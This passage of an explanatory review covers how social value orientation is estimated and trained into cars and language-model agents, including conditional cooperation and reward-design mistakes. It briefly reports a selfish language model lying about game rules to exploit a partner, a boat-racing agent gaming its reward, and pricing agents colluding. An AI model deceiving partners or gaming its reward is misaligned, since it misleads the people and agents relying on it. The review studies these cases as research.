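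McKee and colleagues had not expected perceived competence to lower people's preference for an agent, and they did not settle on an explanation. In the first two studies, people also preferred the error-prone selfish agent to the steady one. A plausible reason is that an error-prone selfish agent takes fewer of the other player's coins.

These results are good evidence that people can roughly infer the weight from behaviour, since participants could tell two settings apart. However, the settings were 45° apart, and the game includes a clearly unkind act. Participants also rated an agent's warmth rather than estimating its SVO, and finer distinctions might be much harder. In the version of Coins that Guo and colleagues tested, agents earned almost the same at 45° as at 90°, so an observer might struggle to tell them apart. Errors also make the weight harder to infer, because agents at 45°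 took more of the other player's coins when the program replaced some of their moves.

### Estimating drivers' SVO on a highway

A program can compare many candidate angles with what a driver does. In 2019, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, did this for human drivers in recorded traffic on US Highway 101. They first used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it, to learn what drivers value. They then estimated a driver's SVO in four steps:

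1. Take a range of candidate angles and use the cosine and sine formula to give the driver a different reward for each.
2. For each candidate, calculate how the driver would move if all drivers chose their best responses to one another.
3. Compare each calculated path with the driver's actual path, and treat a candidate as more likely the closer the match.
4. Use the resulting estimate to predict the driver's next movements, and repeat the process as new observations arrive.

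Suppose a car needs to turn left across the path of an oncoming one. The model predicts that the oncoming driver will cover 20 metres in the next two seconds if their social weight is 0°, but will brake and cover 15 if it is 45°. The driver covers 16 metres. With a bell-shaped likelihood and a standard deviation of 2 metres, the 45° candidate gets 87 per cent of the probability, and the average estimate is 39°. If both candidates had predicted the same distance, each would get half the probability, and the estimate would be 22.5° whatever the driver's true weight.

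An estimate is therefore informative only while the cars affect each other. Schwarting and colleagues showed this in a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°. The estimate was inaccurate and uncertain at first, quickly approached 80° when the cars began to compete for space, and drifted away again after the merge.

For human drivers the true angle is unknown, so the researchers measured how well the estimates helped to predict drivers' paths in 92 merges.

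| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline: each driver treats the others as moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to one another, all at 0° | 0.947 |
| Drivers respond to one another, best fixed SVO for each encounter | 0.821 |
| Drivers respond to one another, SVO estimated continuously | 0.753 |

The reported 25 per cent improvement from estimating SVO is relative to the baseline, in which drivers do not negotiate at all. Relative to the model in which everyone responds selfishly, the improvement is about 20 per cent. Both figures refer to squared error, and a 25 per cent reduction in squared error corresponds to a reduction of about 13 per cent in the typical error in distance.

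The estimate is useful because it improves predictions, but this does not show that each driver has a stable angle. In one merge, the driver in the target lane seemed selfish at first, more prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, and selfish again once the other car was in. Because the estimate changed during the encounter, while a trained agent's social weight would have stayed the same, it describes a driver's current conduct more than a lasting disposition. The researchers also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, which may have as much to do with their lane ending as with their character.

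Later work uses the same basic idea. For example, *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates a surrounding vehicle's SVO with inverse reinforcement learning to help predict its path.

### Two other measures of cooperative driving

Some outcomes are hard to assign to one driver. Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, pointed out that avoiding a collision benefits both, and they used a different division:

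utility = cos θ × individual reward + sin θ × group reward

The individual reward depends on a driver's progress and on how closely the driver keeps to the planned path. The group reward is higher when the two cars' closest approach leaves a wider gap and is further in the future. The angle θ, called the Interaction Preference Value, runs from −90° to 90°.

The researchers filmed an intersection in Shanghai during the evening rush hour and obtained 613 pairs of cars, one turning left and one going straight. They estimated θ by comparing the cars' paths with paths simulated for many values of θ. Using these estimates reduced the average error in predicting the cars' movement over the next 1.2 seconds by 9.0 per cent, and the error in their final position by 14.5 per cent. The table gives the average estimates of θ in degrees.

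| What the left-turning car did | Its average θ | Average θ of the car going straight |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded | 11° | 1° |
| Went first, with positive θ | 15° | 3° |
| Went first, with negative θ | −19° | −2° |

Cars that went first scored both above and below those that yielded, so an observer cannot infer θ from the order in which two cars cross. Differences in θ showed more in how the cars crossed. Left-turning drivers with a positive θ took a straighter path, which moved the point of conflict away from the oncoming car.

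Drivers with a negative θ usually began with more time to spare (3.5 seconds compared with 2.8), and the final safety margins of the two groups did not differ significantly. Zhao and colleagues think drivers use competitive moves to show that they will not yield. If so, a negative θ may reflect a signal that helps both drivers coordinate, rather than hostility.

A positive θ is equally ambiguous, because a driver who worries only about damage to their own car will also keep well away from others and so score as cooperative.

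Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, calculated SVO directly from motion, without trying to infer a motive. Each car's outcome is its speed divided by its distance from the point where the paths cross, and its SVO is the arctangent of the other car's outcome divided by its own. If both cars are 20 metres away, one at 5 metres per second and the other at 10, the slower car has an SVO of 63° and the faster one 27°. The slower driver gets 63° whether they are generous, distracted or having engine trouble. The two angles always add to 90°, so if one driver scores above 45°, the other must score below it, even when both slow down to let the other go first.

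Estimates of drivers' social value orientation (SVO) can help a simulated car imitate people. When Tong and colleagues rewarded cars for matching the SVO of recorded drivers, the cars crossed in the same order as the drivers in 16 of 17 test cases. Cars rewarded for matching the drivers' speed did so in 13.

### Different motives for the same yielding

A short example shows why an estimate of a driver's motive can be wrong even with a lot of data. A car can go first or yield to an oncoming one. Going first gains it 4 units of progress and costs the oncoming car 6. It also carries some risk of a crash, and the crash penalty does not depend on c, as on the narrow street. The advantage of going first is then

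(1 − c) × 4 − c × 6 − expected chance of a crash × crash penalty

The table compares three cars.

| Car | c | Crash penalty | Expected chance of a crash | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and cautious | 0 | 50 | 10% | 4 − 0 − 5 = −1 |
| Cooperative | 0.4 | 10 | 10% | 2.4 − 2.4 − 1 = −1 |
| Selfish and pessimistic | 0 | 10 | 50% | 4 − 0 − 5 = −1 |

All three cars prefer to yield, and by exactly the same amount. If they choose with some randomness, as the cars on the narrow street did, they go first equally often, in about 27 per cent of such meetings at a temperature of 1. An observer therefore could not tell which car is cooperative, even after watching the same meeting thousands of times.

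A car can yield because of a social weight, caution, its beliefs about the other driver or a lack of skill. A car that yields because it is pessimistic about the danger may have a false belief, for instance that oncoming drivers never give way. It may also be right about the danger because it steers or brakes poorly.

Zhao and colleagues assumed that all drivers share the same reward terms and differ only in θ. A similar assumption in this example would give every car a crash penalty of 10 and an expected crash risk of 10 per cent. The best estimate of c would then be 0.4 for all three cars, and more data would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

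An observer can tell the cars apart only in a meeting where their motives lead to different choices. Suppose the oncoming car would lose only 1 unit by waiting, instead of 6. The cooperative car now gains 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1 by going first, so it usually goes, while the two selfish cars still prefer to yield. A developer can arrange such meetings in a simulator, but a driver on a real street has to judge from the meetings that occur, often without knowing how much the other side would lose.

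The opposite problem also exists, since agents with the same weight can behave differently, as the takers and servers in the resource-sharing games did.

### Watching the same agent with different partners

The same ambiguity arises more generally when researchers try to recover the rewards of several interacting agents, because many reward functions can account for the same equilibrium behaviour (*DIML*, 2026). *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers what one can learn from a single fixed pair of policies. The exact reward can be impossible to recover, and sometimes so is even a reward that would lead to nearly the same best responses. *MA-UITD* (2026) aims only to find a reward that fits an agent's actions given what the agent expects the others to do, and does not claim that this is the agent's true reward.

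Reproducing agents' behaviour is easier than explaining it. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAMQL, a method that learns how good each action is for an agent, averaged over what the others are likely to do, and works back from these values to a reward. At a simulated intersection with four cars, the learned drivers earned an average reward of 1.71, almost the same as the 1.72 of the drivers they had learned from. The original drivers received 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision, with no weight on anyone else's outcome. Their careful negotiation over who went first could therefore look cooperative, though it was selfish and collision-averse.

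Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate an agent's social weight from its own goals. In their model, an agent's reward is

reward = own + λ × average of the others'

which corresponds to c = λ/(1 + λ) when λ is above −1. They proved that λ can be impossible to separate from an agent's own reward in one group but becomes identifiable when each agent acts in two sufficiently different groups. The proof requires, among other things, that the agents know one another's rewards and have the same λ towards everyone.

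Watching an agent with a new partner helps an observer infer whether it cares about its partners. For example, a cook who keeps passing ingredients to a colleague who enjoys serving meals may care about the colleague or may simply like passing ingredients. An observer who has seen only this pair cannot tell which. If the next colleague enjoys cooking but not serving, a cook who cares will start helping in a different way, while one who likes passing ingredients will carry on as before.

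Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on randomly generated three-player games, with λ between −5 and 5. In the table, random guessing would produce an error of 1. Every method used the same total number of observations.

| Method | Groups observed | Error in λ | Error in own rewards (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best new method | Several | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| Best new method | One | 0.352 | 0.474 |
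| Simpler new method | Several | 0.040 | 0.091 |
| Simpler new method | One | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| MAMQL, adapted to estimate λ | One | 0.855 | 1.526 |

MAMQL inferred the weight λ little better than guessing, although it had imitated behaviour well in the study by Haynam and colleagues. The simpler new method did surprisingly well with a single group but was less reliable in four-player games. The errors are squared, so even the best result, 0.024, corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6 on a scale from −5 to 5.

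A second experiment comes closer to a test of transfer. Three simulated chefs, each selfish or slightly spiteful (λ between −0.25 and 0), worked in pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated the chefs' own rewards and used them to build an AI partner that could be set to any level of altruism, including levels no chef had shown. When the estimates came from observing all three pairs, the human-like chef did almost as well with this partner as with one given the true rewards. With estimates from only one pair, the error in the chef's results was 13 times as large. With MAMQL's estimates, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes made its results worse, because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of the chef's reward.

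All the demonstrations came from simulated agents that behaved as the model assumed, apart from some randomness. Real people may not know what their partners want, and they may care more about some partners than others. The method also needs repeated observations of the same individuals, which is realistic for colleagues or a company's fleet of cars but not for strangers who meet once on a road.

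### Checking an angle against a known target

An observer who knows the reward formula might try to calculate the angle from an agent's average reward for itself and its average reward for others. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used this method to check trained cars. The cars learned from a mixture of selfish, prosocial and altruistic driving, while an extra term in training pushed them towards a target angle. The reward for others measured how a car affected nearby traffic, and was positive when the car yielded and negative when it forced others to slow down.

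| Target angle | Angle from behaviour, grid-world crossing | Angle from behaviour, driving simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −42° | 0° |
| 45° | 39° | 30° |
| 90° | 152° | 131° |

The measured angles are in the right order in both settings, which supports the direction test. However, the same target produced different angles in each setting, so the values do not transfer.

Imperfect training may explain part of the gap, but the measure would be misleading even for perfectly trained agents. A car that gives no weight to others' rewards will often slow them down. If it gains 10 and others lose 9, its measured angle is −42°, the same as that of a car rewarded when others do badly. In the grid world, the car with an altruistic target stopped before the crossing and never went through, so its own result was negative and its measured angle exceeded 90°. A car trained on the same mixture without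 a target behaved identically, so an observer could not tell from their behaviour which car had the altruistic target.

Other simple indicators have similar problems. Among the simulated drivers that supplied the examples, the selfish and altruistic ones both collided in 29 per cent of episodes, compared with 25 per cent for the prosocial ones. The average result for the surrounding traffic was nearly the same with a prosocial driver (12.16) as with an altruistic one (12.24). The altruistic driver differed mainly in how much it gave up, earning 2.47 for itself compared with the prosocial driver's 6.76. An observer who looked only at the benefit to others would miss this difference.

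Koev suggests that regulators could use the measured angle to verify that a car's social behaviour matches its intended design. The results suggest that regulators would first need to know what angle a correctly working car produces on each kind of road. Otherwise, a reading of −42° would look like evidence of spite even if the car's designer had set the weight on others to zero.

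## Exploitation by selfish partners and conditional cooperation

A fixed social weight stays the same however the partner behaves, so a gain to a partner that always takes advantage counts as much as a gain to one that returns favours. The argument against a fixed weight runs in four steps:

1. Above a certain weight, cooperating is the agent's best choice whatever its partner does.
2. Training therefore produces an agent that cooperates with everyone.
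3. A selfish partner that learns from experience finds out that it can defect and still receive the agent's cooperation.
4. The considerate agent ends up with less than a selfish agent would have earned in its place, and its partner has learned to be selfish.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent at c = 0.5 that cooperates for ten rounds with a partner that always defects earns nothing, while the partner collects 50 points. A selfish agent would have earned 10 points against the same partner.

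Even with a fixed weight, a network that can see its partner's earlier moves could learn to cooperate conditionally, retaliating against defection because this may bring the partner back to cooperation. But a high weight makes retaliation reduce the agent's immediate payoff. At c = 0.5, the agent's effective payoff is 2.5 when its partner exploits it, 1 when both defect and 3 when both cooperate. It loses 1.5 in one round of retaliation and gains only 0.5 in each later round of restored cooperation, so it needs more than three such rounds for a net gain. A selfish agent, by contrast, gains 1 immediately when it stops cooperating with a defector. Above c = 0.6, the considerate agent has no reason to retaliate, because its effective payoff is higher when it is exploited than when both cooperate.

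### Learning to play against fixed weights

To test how a selfish learner responds to such agents, Madhushani and colleagues froze the agents they had trained at different angles and trained a new agent against them, rewarding it only for its own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner defected against every partner. The researchers explain that the frozen agents had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what the other player did, and defecting is the best response to both.

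Their choice of angles may partly explain this. The prosocial agents had angles of 60° and 75°, which correspond to c = 0.63 and c = 0.79. Both weights are above 0.6, so these agents had no motive to punish a defector. The result is good evidence about strongly altruistic agents, but it doesn't show whether agents with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would learn to retaliate.

The learner then played with unfamiliar partners, some of which used tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained for each test scores 1, the learner scored 0.74, while a learner trained only against selfish agents scored 0.78. Training with considerate agents had not made the learner more cooperative or successful in this game.

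In Stag Hunt, the learner tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. A selfish learner has no reason to exploit a considerate partner in this game, because cooperating with a cooperator earns more reward than defecting. In Chicken, the learner adapted in the opposite direction, holding out against partners that usually yielded and yielding to those that usually held out. A driver who learned this way on the narrow street would go first whenever they recognised a considerate driver.

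### A test with language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, compared fixed and conditional cooperation in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.** The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers called the actions A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.
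- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends one message before both make their claims, and the game reveals the hands after the round.

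In the two splitting games, the players make their claims at the same time. If they claim more items than there are, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. In Trust-and-Split, two greedy players therefore get five coins each, worth an average of 27.5 points. If the player with the winning hand always gets all ten coins, each player averages 50 points.

The researchers first trained several small open models to maximize their own reward, using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. All the models became greedy in all three games, although in the Prisoner's Dilemma they had started out more cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands and then claimed every coin.

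For the main comparison, the researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated training with eight random seeds. In Trust-and-Split, they trained it either on its own reward, on the sum of both players' rewards (equivalent to c = 0.5), or with Advantage Alignment, which makes helping a partner depend on how the game has gone so far. The table shows the average points per round that the agent in each row scored against the partner in each column, over 256 games per seed.

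| Agent's training | Against own reward | Against summed reward | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Two agents trained on the summed reward came very close to the maximum. But against a selfish partner, such an agent earned 10 points less per round than a selfish agent would have. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment earned only 1.3 points less than a selfish one.

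The selfish agent gained almost nothing from exploiting the considerate one. It earned 50.6 points, compared with 49.9 for a considerate agent in its place, but its partner lost more than 32 points as a result. The agents trained with Advantage Alignment protected themselves well, but they also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1.

In the other two games, Piche and colleagues used hand-written programs that always cooperate or always defect, instead of training agents on the summed reward. In Split No-Comm, a cooperator earned 68 points per round against a defector's 142. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 82 against a defector's 87, and 110 each when paired with each other, about 86 per cent of the maximum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a defector.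 An agent that plays this way for ten rounds earns 9 points against a defector's 14.

The researchers also trained selfish models against frozen opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the learner began to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps. Some of its gains came from lying about the rules. In one kind of exchange, it said that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and claimed fewer coins. An agent with a fixed social weight could also be vulnerable to lying, since a partner that exaggerates how much it would gain will receive more. When the frozen opponent had instead trained with Advantage Alignment, the selfish learner learned to cooperate.

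Some language models adapt to their partners without this training. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models cooperated with generous partners and largely stopped cooperating with extortionate ones, which try to take most of the gain from cooperation. Two instruction-tuned models barely adapted, and one of them, a Llama model, tended to cooperate more with the extortionate partners.

### How Advantage Alignment works

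An action's advantage is how much better it turned out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage for the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

credit = own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × sum of own recent advantages

The sum gives more weight to recent rounds, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β is 1 and, ignoring a small discount, the sum is +2 after a good run and −2 after a bad one. The table compares the credit with the score under a fixed weight of c = 0.5.

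| Action | Credit after a good run | Credit after a bad run | Score at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the agent 1, gives the partner 3 | 5 | −7 | 1 |
| Gives the agent 1, costs the partner 3 | −5 | 7 | −1 |

Training therefore reinforces helpful actions after a good run and harmful ones after a bad run. In effect, the weight on the partner rises when the agent does well and falls when it does badly, and can become negative. With a fixed weight, the helpful action scores the same after both runs.

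A social weight adds the partner's outcome to the agent's objective, whereas an agent trained with Advantage Alignment still pursues only its own reward. The derivation in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* assumes that the partner also maximises its own reward and is more likely to choose an action the more it expects to gain from it. Under these assumptions, an agent can influence its partner by rewarding cooperation. Training requires both players' rewards, but the trained agent reacts only to what it observes.

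This conditional behaviour is harder to train than a fixed weight. Two of the eight training runs by Piche and colleagues became greedy, which lowered the averages in the table. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs failed and the model's output became malformed. Agents also become greedy when β is too small, and they can learn to worsen their own results when it is too large, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

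The method has also worked with more than two players. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* tested it in a harvesting game in which five copies of an agent shared apple bushes with two greedy visitors. The best of ten trained agents kept more bushes alive for longer than agents trained on either their own reward or the summed reward.

### Adjusting the weight to the partner

Another approach changes the social weight during play. Baumann (2022) called this gradual tit-for-tat in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis at University College London. Each agent maximises its own outcome plus α times its partner's, with α between 0 and 1, which corresponds to c between 0 and 0.5. It estimates the partner's α and sets its own to the same value, or slightly higher to give the partner the benefit of the doubt.

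Baumann described two ways for an agent to estimate its partner's α. It can compare the partner's actions with those it would expect at each value of α, or it can work out which value would explain the rewards it has been receiving. The first method resembles the way Schwarting and colleagues estimated drivers' angles, and it can lead to the same mistakes. The agent will be too generous if it mistakes a cautious driver for a considerate one, and too harsh if it mistakes a clumsy partner for a selfish one.

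The small bonus for the partner matters because errors can accumulate. If two agents start at α = 1 and each underestimates the other by 10 per cent, their weights fall to 0.35 after ten adjustments and continue towards zero. Adding 0.05 each time stops the decline at 0.5. Against a partner that never cooperates, an agent would keep a weight of only 0.05 and do favours only if the partner gained more than 20 times what the agent lost.

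Baumann did not test the method. The thesis assumes that the pair's total rises with each agent's social weight. This doesn't always hold, because two considerate firms can stay in an expensive shared warehouse that selfish firms would leave.

Older methods switch between two policies instead of adjusting by degrees. The agents in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) start by cooperating, defend themselves against defectors and try to return to cooperation. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), "imitator" agents learned to match the behaviour of selfish "innovator" agents, which gave the innovators a reason to behave better.

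Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, removed the need to know the partner's rewards. Their agent learns how valuable each combination of actions is to itself, then estimates the partner's value as what the outcome would be worth to itself if their roles were swapped. It learns one policy that maximises its own value plus a multiple of the partner's, and another that maximises its own value minus a multiple of the partner's. These correspond to a positive and a negative social weight, and the agent switches between them according to a running measure of how cooperative the partner has been.

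A single agent that switched this way led ordinary selfish learners to cooperate in games where they would otherwise have defected. The method does not require equal payoffs, but both players must have the same actions and rank the main outcomes in the same order, so it suits two cars on a narrow street better than a car and a pedestrian.

### Fines and exchanged rewards

An agent can also punish a defector directly instead of withdrawing its help. But punishing lowers the punisher's own reward, so a selfish agent would rather leave it to others, and a considerate one also dislikes the harm it does. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) built automatic punishment into their agents. Each agent first learns which actions by others would reduce its own reward most. It then gives up some of its own reward to penalize anyone who takes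 such an action, with larger penalties for more harmful actions.

In a public goods game with partial contributions, the agents imposed the full fine on players who gave nothing, 79 per cent of it on those who gave a tenth, and 70 per cent on those who gave a fifth. The agents also kept track of whether their fines worked. If a player continued to defect, they fined it less often, so they lost less of their own payoff punishing a partner that would not change.

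Small fines can make cooperation worthwhile. In the basic game, with five players and a multiplier of 3, a player who contributes 1 unit gets 0.6 back and so loses 0.4. If each of the four others fines a non-contributor more than 0.1, contributing is the better choice. In practice, the agents needed fines of at least 0.3 to cooperate reliably at every cost of punishing that Tang and colleagues tried.

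These agents treat an action as defection if it harms them, so they could punish a competitor for taking an apple fairly. The method also needs an environment in which agents can fine one another. Cars have no safe way to punish each other, since blocking an inconsiderate driver would delay both cars and could cause a crash.

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), agents exchange incentives through a protocol called DRIVE. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. If a defector reports 5 and the partner it exploited has been averaging 0, the reply is −5. The defector then learns from a reward of 0 and its partner from a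 reward of 5.

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, this produces the same payoffs as if both players had c = 1, but only while both take part. If a defector never reports its reward, its partner learns from the ordinary payoffs and has no reason to keep cooperating. False replies are a greater danger because, as Altmann and colleagues acknowledge, they could penalize agents that had done nothing wrong.

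The exchange also changes only the rewards agents learn from, so the defector's owner still keeps the 5 points. An owner who wants the highest real payoff may therefore refuse the protocol, just as they may have no reason to adopt a social weight.

Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE for rewards whose scale changes over time, and it maintained cooperation where methods with fixed incentives often failed. A linear social weight has a similar advantage because its thresholds do not depend on the scale of the payoffs.

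### When a fixed weight is enough

An agent with a fixed weight doesn't need to estimate its partner's motives, so it can't retaliate by mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points instead of 3 until another accident breaks the pattern. Two players at c = 0.5 return to mutual cooperation in the next round.

When one designer controls all the agents, there may be nobody to exploit them. In Trust-and-Split, two agents trained on the summed reward earned a combined 99.8 points per round, compared with 83.2 for two agents trained with Advantage Alignment. A company that coordinates its own delivery robots would gain little from training them to guard against exploitation by one another. It would still have to avoid very high social weights, which can make every robot wait for the others.

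A fixed weight can also benefit a single agent among selfish learners. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used the linear mix and proved that raising either player's weight in a generalized Stag Hunt makes learning more likely to lead to mutual cooperation. In their simplest experiment, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. Its partner had no reason to exploit it, and the agent itself earned more in the long run.

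The benefit of a single prosocial agent depended on its partner's ability to discover cooperation. In a grid game where plants become more valuable if both players wait, a single patient agent made it easy for its partner to learn to wait too. In another game, where a stag chased the nearest player and hurt anyone who met it alone, a single prosocial agent helped little. In larger groups, a prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could greatly improve the outcome, but one among five agents that all played each other had little influence. Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that if the partner cannot adapt, the agent does better to play selfishly.

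Unconditional yielding is also reasonable when it loses little and the same drivers rarely meet again. In the version of Chicken with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, a player that yields to a pushy one still gets 2, while holding out would leave both with nothing. Retaliation could benefit the player only if it led to later meetings in which the two took turns and averaged 3.5 each. Two strangers on a street have no such later meetings, but other drivers could learn to recognise a model of car that always gives way. The car's owner would then be delayed on every trip, though each delay might be short.

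A designer can limit the loss by choosing a low weight. An agent at c = 0.2 gives up 1 unit only if its partner gains more than 4, whereas at c = 0.5 the partner must gain more than 1. But a low weight doesn't limit the number of favours, so a partner that keeps asking can still take a lot.

The Trust-and-Split results give a rough idea of how many selfish partners it takes to make a fixed weight the worse choice. Suppose a designer must choose between the summed reward and Advantage Alignment, and every partner is either selfish or a copy of the designer's agent. By the averages in the table, the summed reward earns the agent more if fewer than about 49 per cent of its partners are selfish. The limit falls to about 30 per cent if the designer discards the two failed training runs, assuming the agents from those runs scored the same as greedy ones.

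That share can change as partners learn. In Trust-and-Split, partners would have little reason to become selfish, because exploiting a considerate agent brought only 0.7 points more than cooperating with it. In Split No-Comm the gain was about 14 points, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma exploitation brings 5 points instead of 3. When agents belong to different owners and meet repeatedly in games like these two, a fixed weight could lead more partners to become selfish, and an agent that can withdraw its cooperation is the safer choice.

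## Choosing whose interests count and who sets the weight

A social weight can do harm even if no partner takes advantage of it. The weight c sets how much others count, but a designer still has to decide who the others are and how to measure what is good for them. Someone also has to choose c, and an engineer, a regulator and the agent's owner may each prefer a different value.

### Who counts as the other

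On the simulated narrow street, the oncoming car is the only other car whose interests count. Killing and colleagues simulated only two moving cars, so they could not observe how a cooperative car affects the traffic behind it. On a real street, a car that pulls over may hold up the cars behind it.

Suppose a car that pulls over loses 4 units of progress, the oncoming car gains 6, and three cars waiting behind lose 4 each. Yielding then leaves the five cars 10 units worse off in total. A car at c = 0.5 that counts only the oncoming car would still yield, because half of 6 is more than half of 4. If the weight applied to the average of all four other cars, that average would fall by 1.5, and the car would not yield at any c. The eco-driving controller from 2024 could make the opposite mistake, because it counts only the vehicle behind and so would have no reason to let an oncoming car through.

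Toghi and colleagues' merging experiments show harm most clearly, though only in simulation. Cars whose reward included one another's interests but not those of human drivers usually kept the merging driver out, as selfish cars did. A company that rewarded its cars for the average speed of its own fleet could get the same result without intending it.

In a market, the customers may be left out. For the two firms that sell at a price of 1 minus their total output, a higher weight on each other's profit raises the price. The table adds the buyers' gain, which is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid.

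| c | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.180 | 0.420 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

When c rises from 0 to 0.5, the sellers gain 0.028 and the buyers lose 0.097, more than three times as much. A researcher who measured only the players' joint score, as in most experiments with these agents, would record this as successful cooperation. If each seller gave the buyers' interests the same weight as the two firms', output would rise until the price fell to zero, the cost of production here, so no company would choose that setting voluntarily.

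Learning agents can also keep prices high without a social weight. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated simple pricing programs that each learned only from their own profit. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level and punished rivals that cut their prices. Conditional cooperation, which protects an agent from exploitation, can therefore also hold a cartel together. Agents that value each other's profit would have even less reason to undercut each other, but it is still only a theoretical prediction that this would raise prices.

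### When speed stands in for welfare

A designer also needs a measure of how well the others are doing. Speed is easy to observe, but an agent can sometimes make others go faster without helping them. A car that follows a slow driver too closely may get that driver to speed up, which would improve both halves of the reward. A pedestrian who hurries out of a car's way also walks faster. Crosato and colleagues partly guarded against this by reducing the pedestrian's part of the reward when the car is very close.

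The narrow-street reward has a less obvious gap, because it counts the other car's speed only while the two cars are within 80 metres of each other. A longer encounter therefore counts more of the other car's driving. Suppose the cars are 80 metres apart, each travelling at 8 metres per second, on a stretch where they could pass without slowing down. If both keep going, they meet after 5 seconds, and the other car has covered 40 metres. If the first car stops, they meet after 10 seconds, and the other car has covered 80 metres. The other car's trip takes the same time either way, but it contributes twice as much to the first car's reward before they meet if the first car stops.

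Waiting mostly postpones the first car's reward for its own progress, so the car may get more reward overall by stopping. Killing and colleagues did not test whether their cars had learned to do this. If they had, that could be another reason very cooperative cars took longer to cross.

Tian and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting only other drivers' safety and comfort. But such a car won't help a driver who needs to change lanes before an exit unless missing the exit would also be dangerous or uncomfortable.

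Researchers have documented agents exploiting gaps like these, though in rewards for the agent's own results. In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. A designer of considerate cars could look for similar behaviour by measuring something the reward leaves out, such as the other car's total travel time or how often people brake hard.

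### Below zero, by choice or by mistake

A social weight can be negative, and researchers sometimes make it so on purpose. Tian and colleagues used an angle of −45° to create difficult traffic for testing other systems. Madhushani and colleagues' agents at −15° sometimes destroyed food that everyone could eat. Owners may also have a motive to choose a negative weight, since a spiteful responder gets a better deal in the one-offer bargaining game. If a developer trains one policy conditioned on the weight across the whole range to get varied traffic, anyone who can change that input can make the policy spiteful.

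A programming mistake could have the same effect. In the angle form, flipping the sign of φ, for example from 45° to −45°, reverses the weight on the other's outcome and leaves the weight on the agent's own outcome unchanged. A mistake can also happen when a designer switches from measuring a benefit, such as others' speed, to measuring a cost, such as their delay. If the designer forgets to change the plus sign to a minus, the agent earns reward for delaying others.

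Such a mistake might be hard to notice. The table shows it applied to the narrow-street reward at a top speed of 8 metres per second.

| What happens in one step | Selfish car, c = 0 | c = 0.3 as intended | c = 0.3 with the other's sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| This car drives, the other waits | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| The other drives, this car waits | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Both stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

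The flipped car gains 0.80 per step by going first instead of waiting, the same as a selfish car. It still loses reward for crashing and gets the bonus for arriving, so it would steer well and look like an ordinary pushy driver. The difference shows only when it cannot go first. A selfish car that has to wait gets the same reward whether or not the other car gets through, but the flipped car gets more if both stand still.

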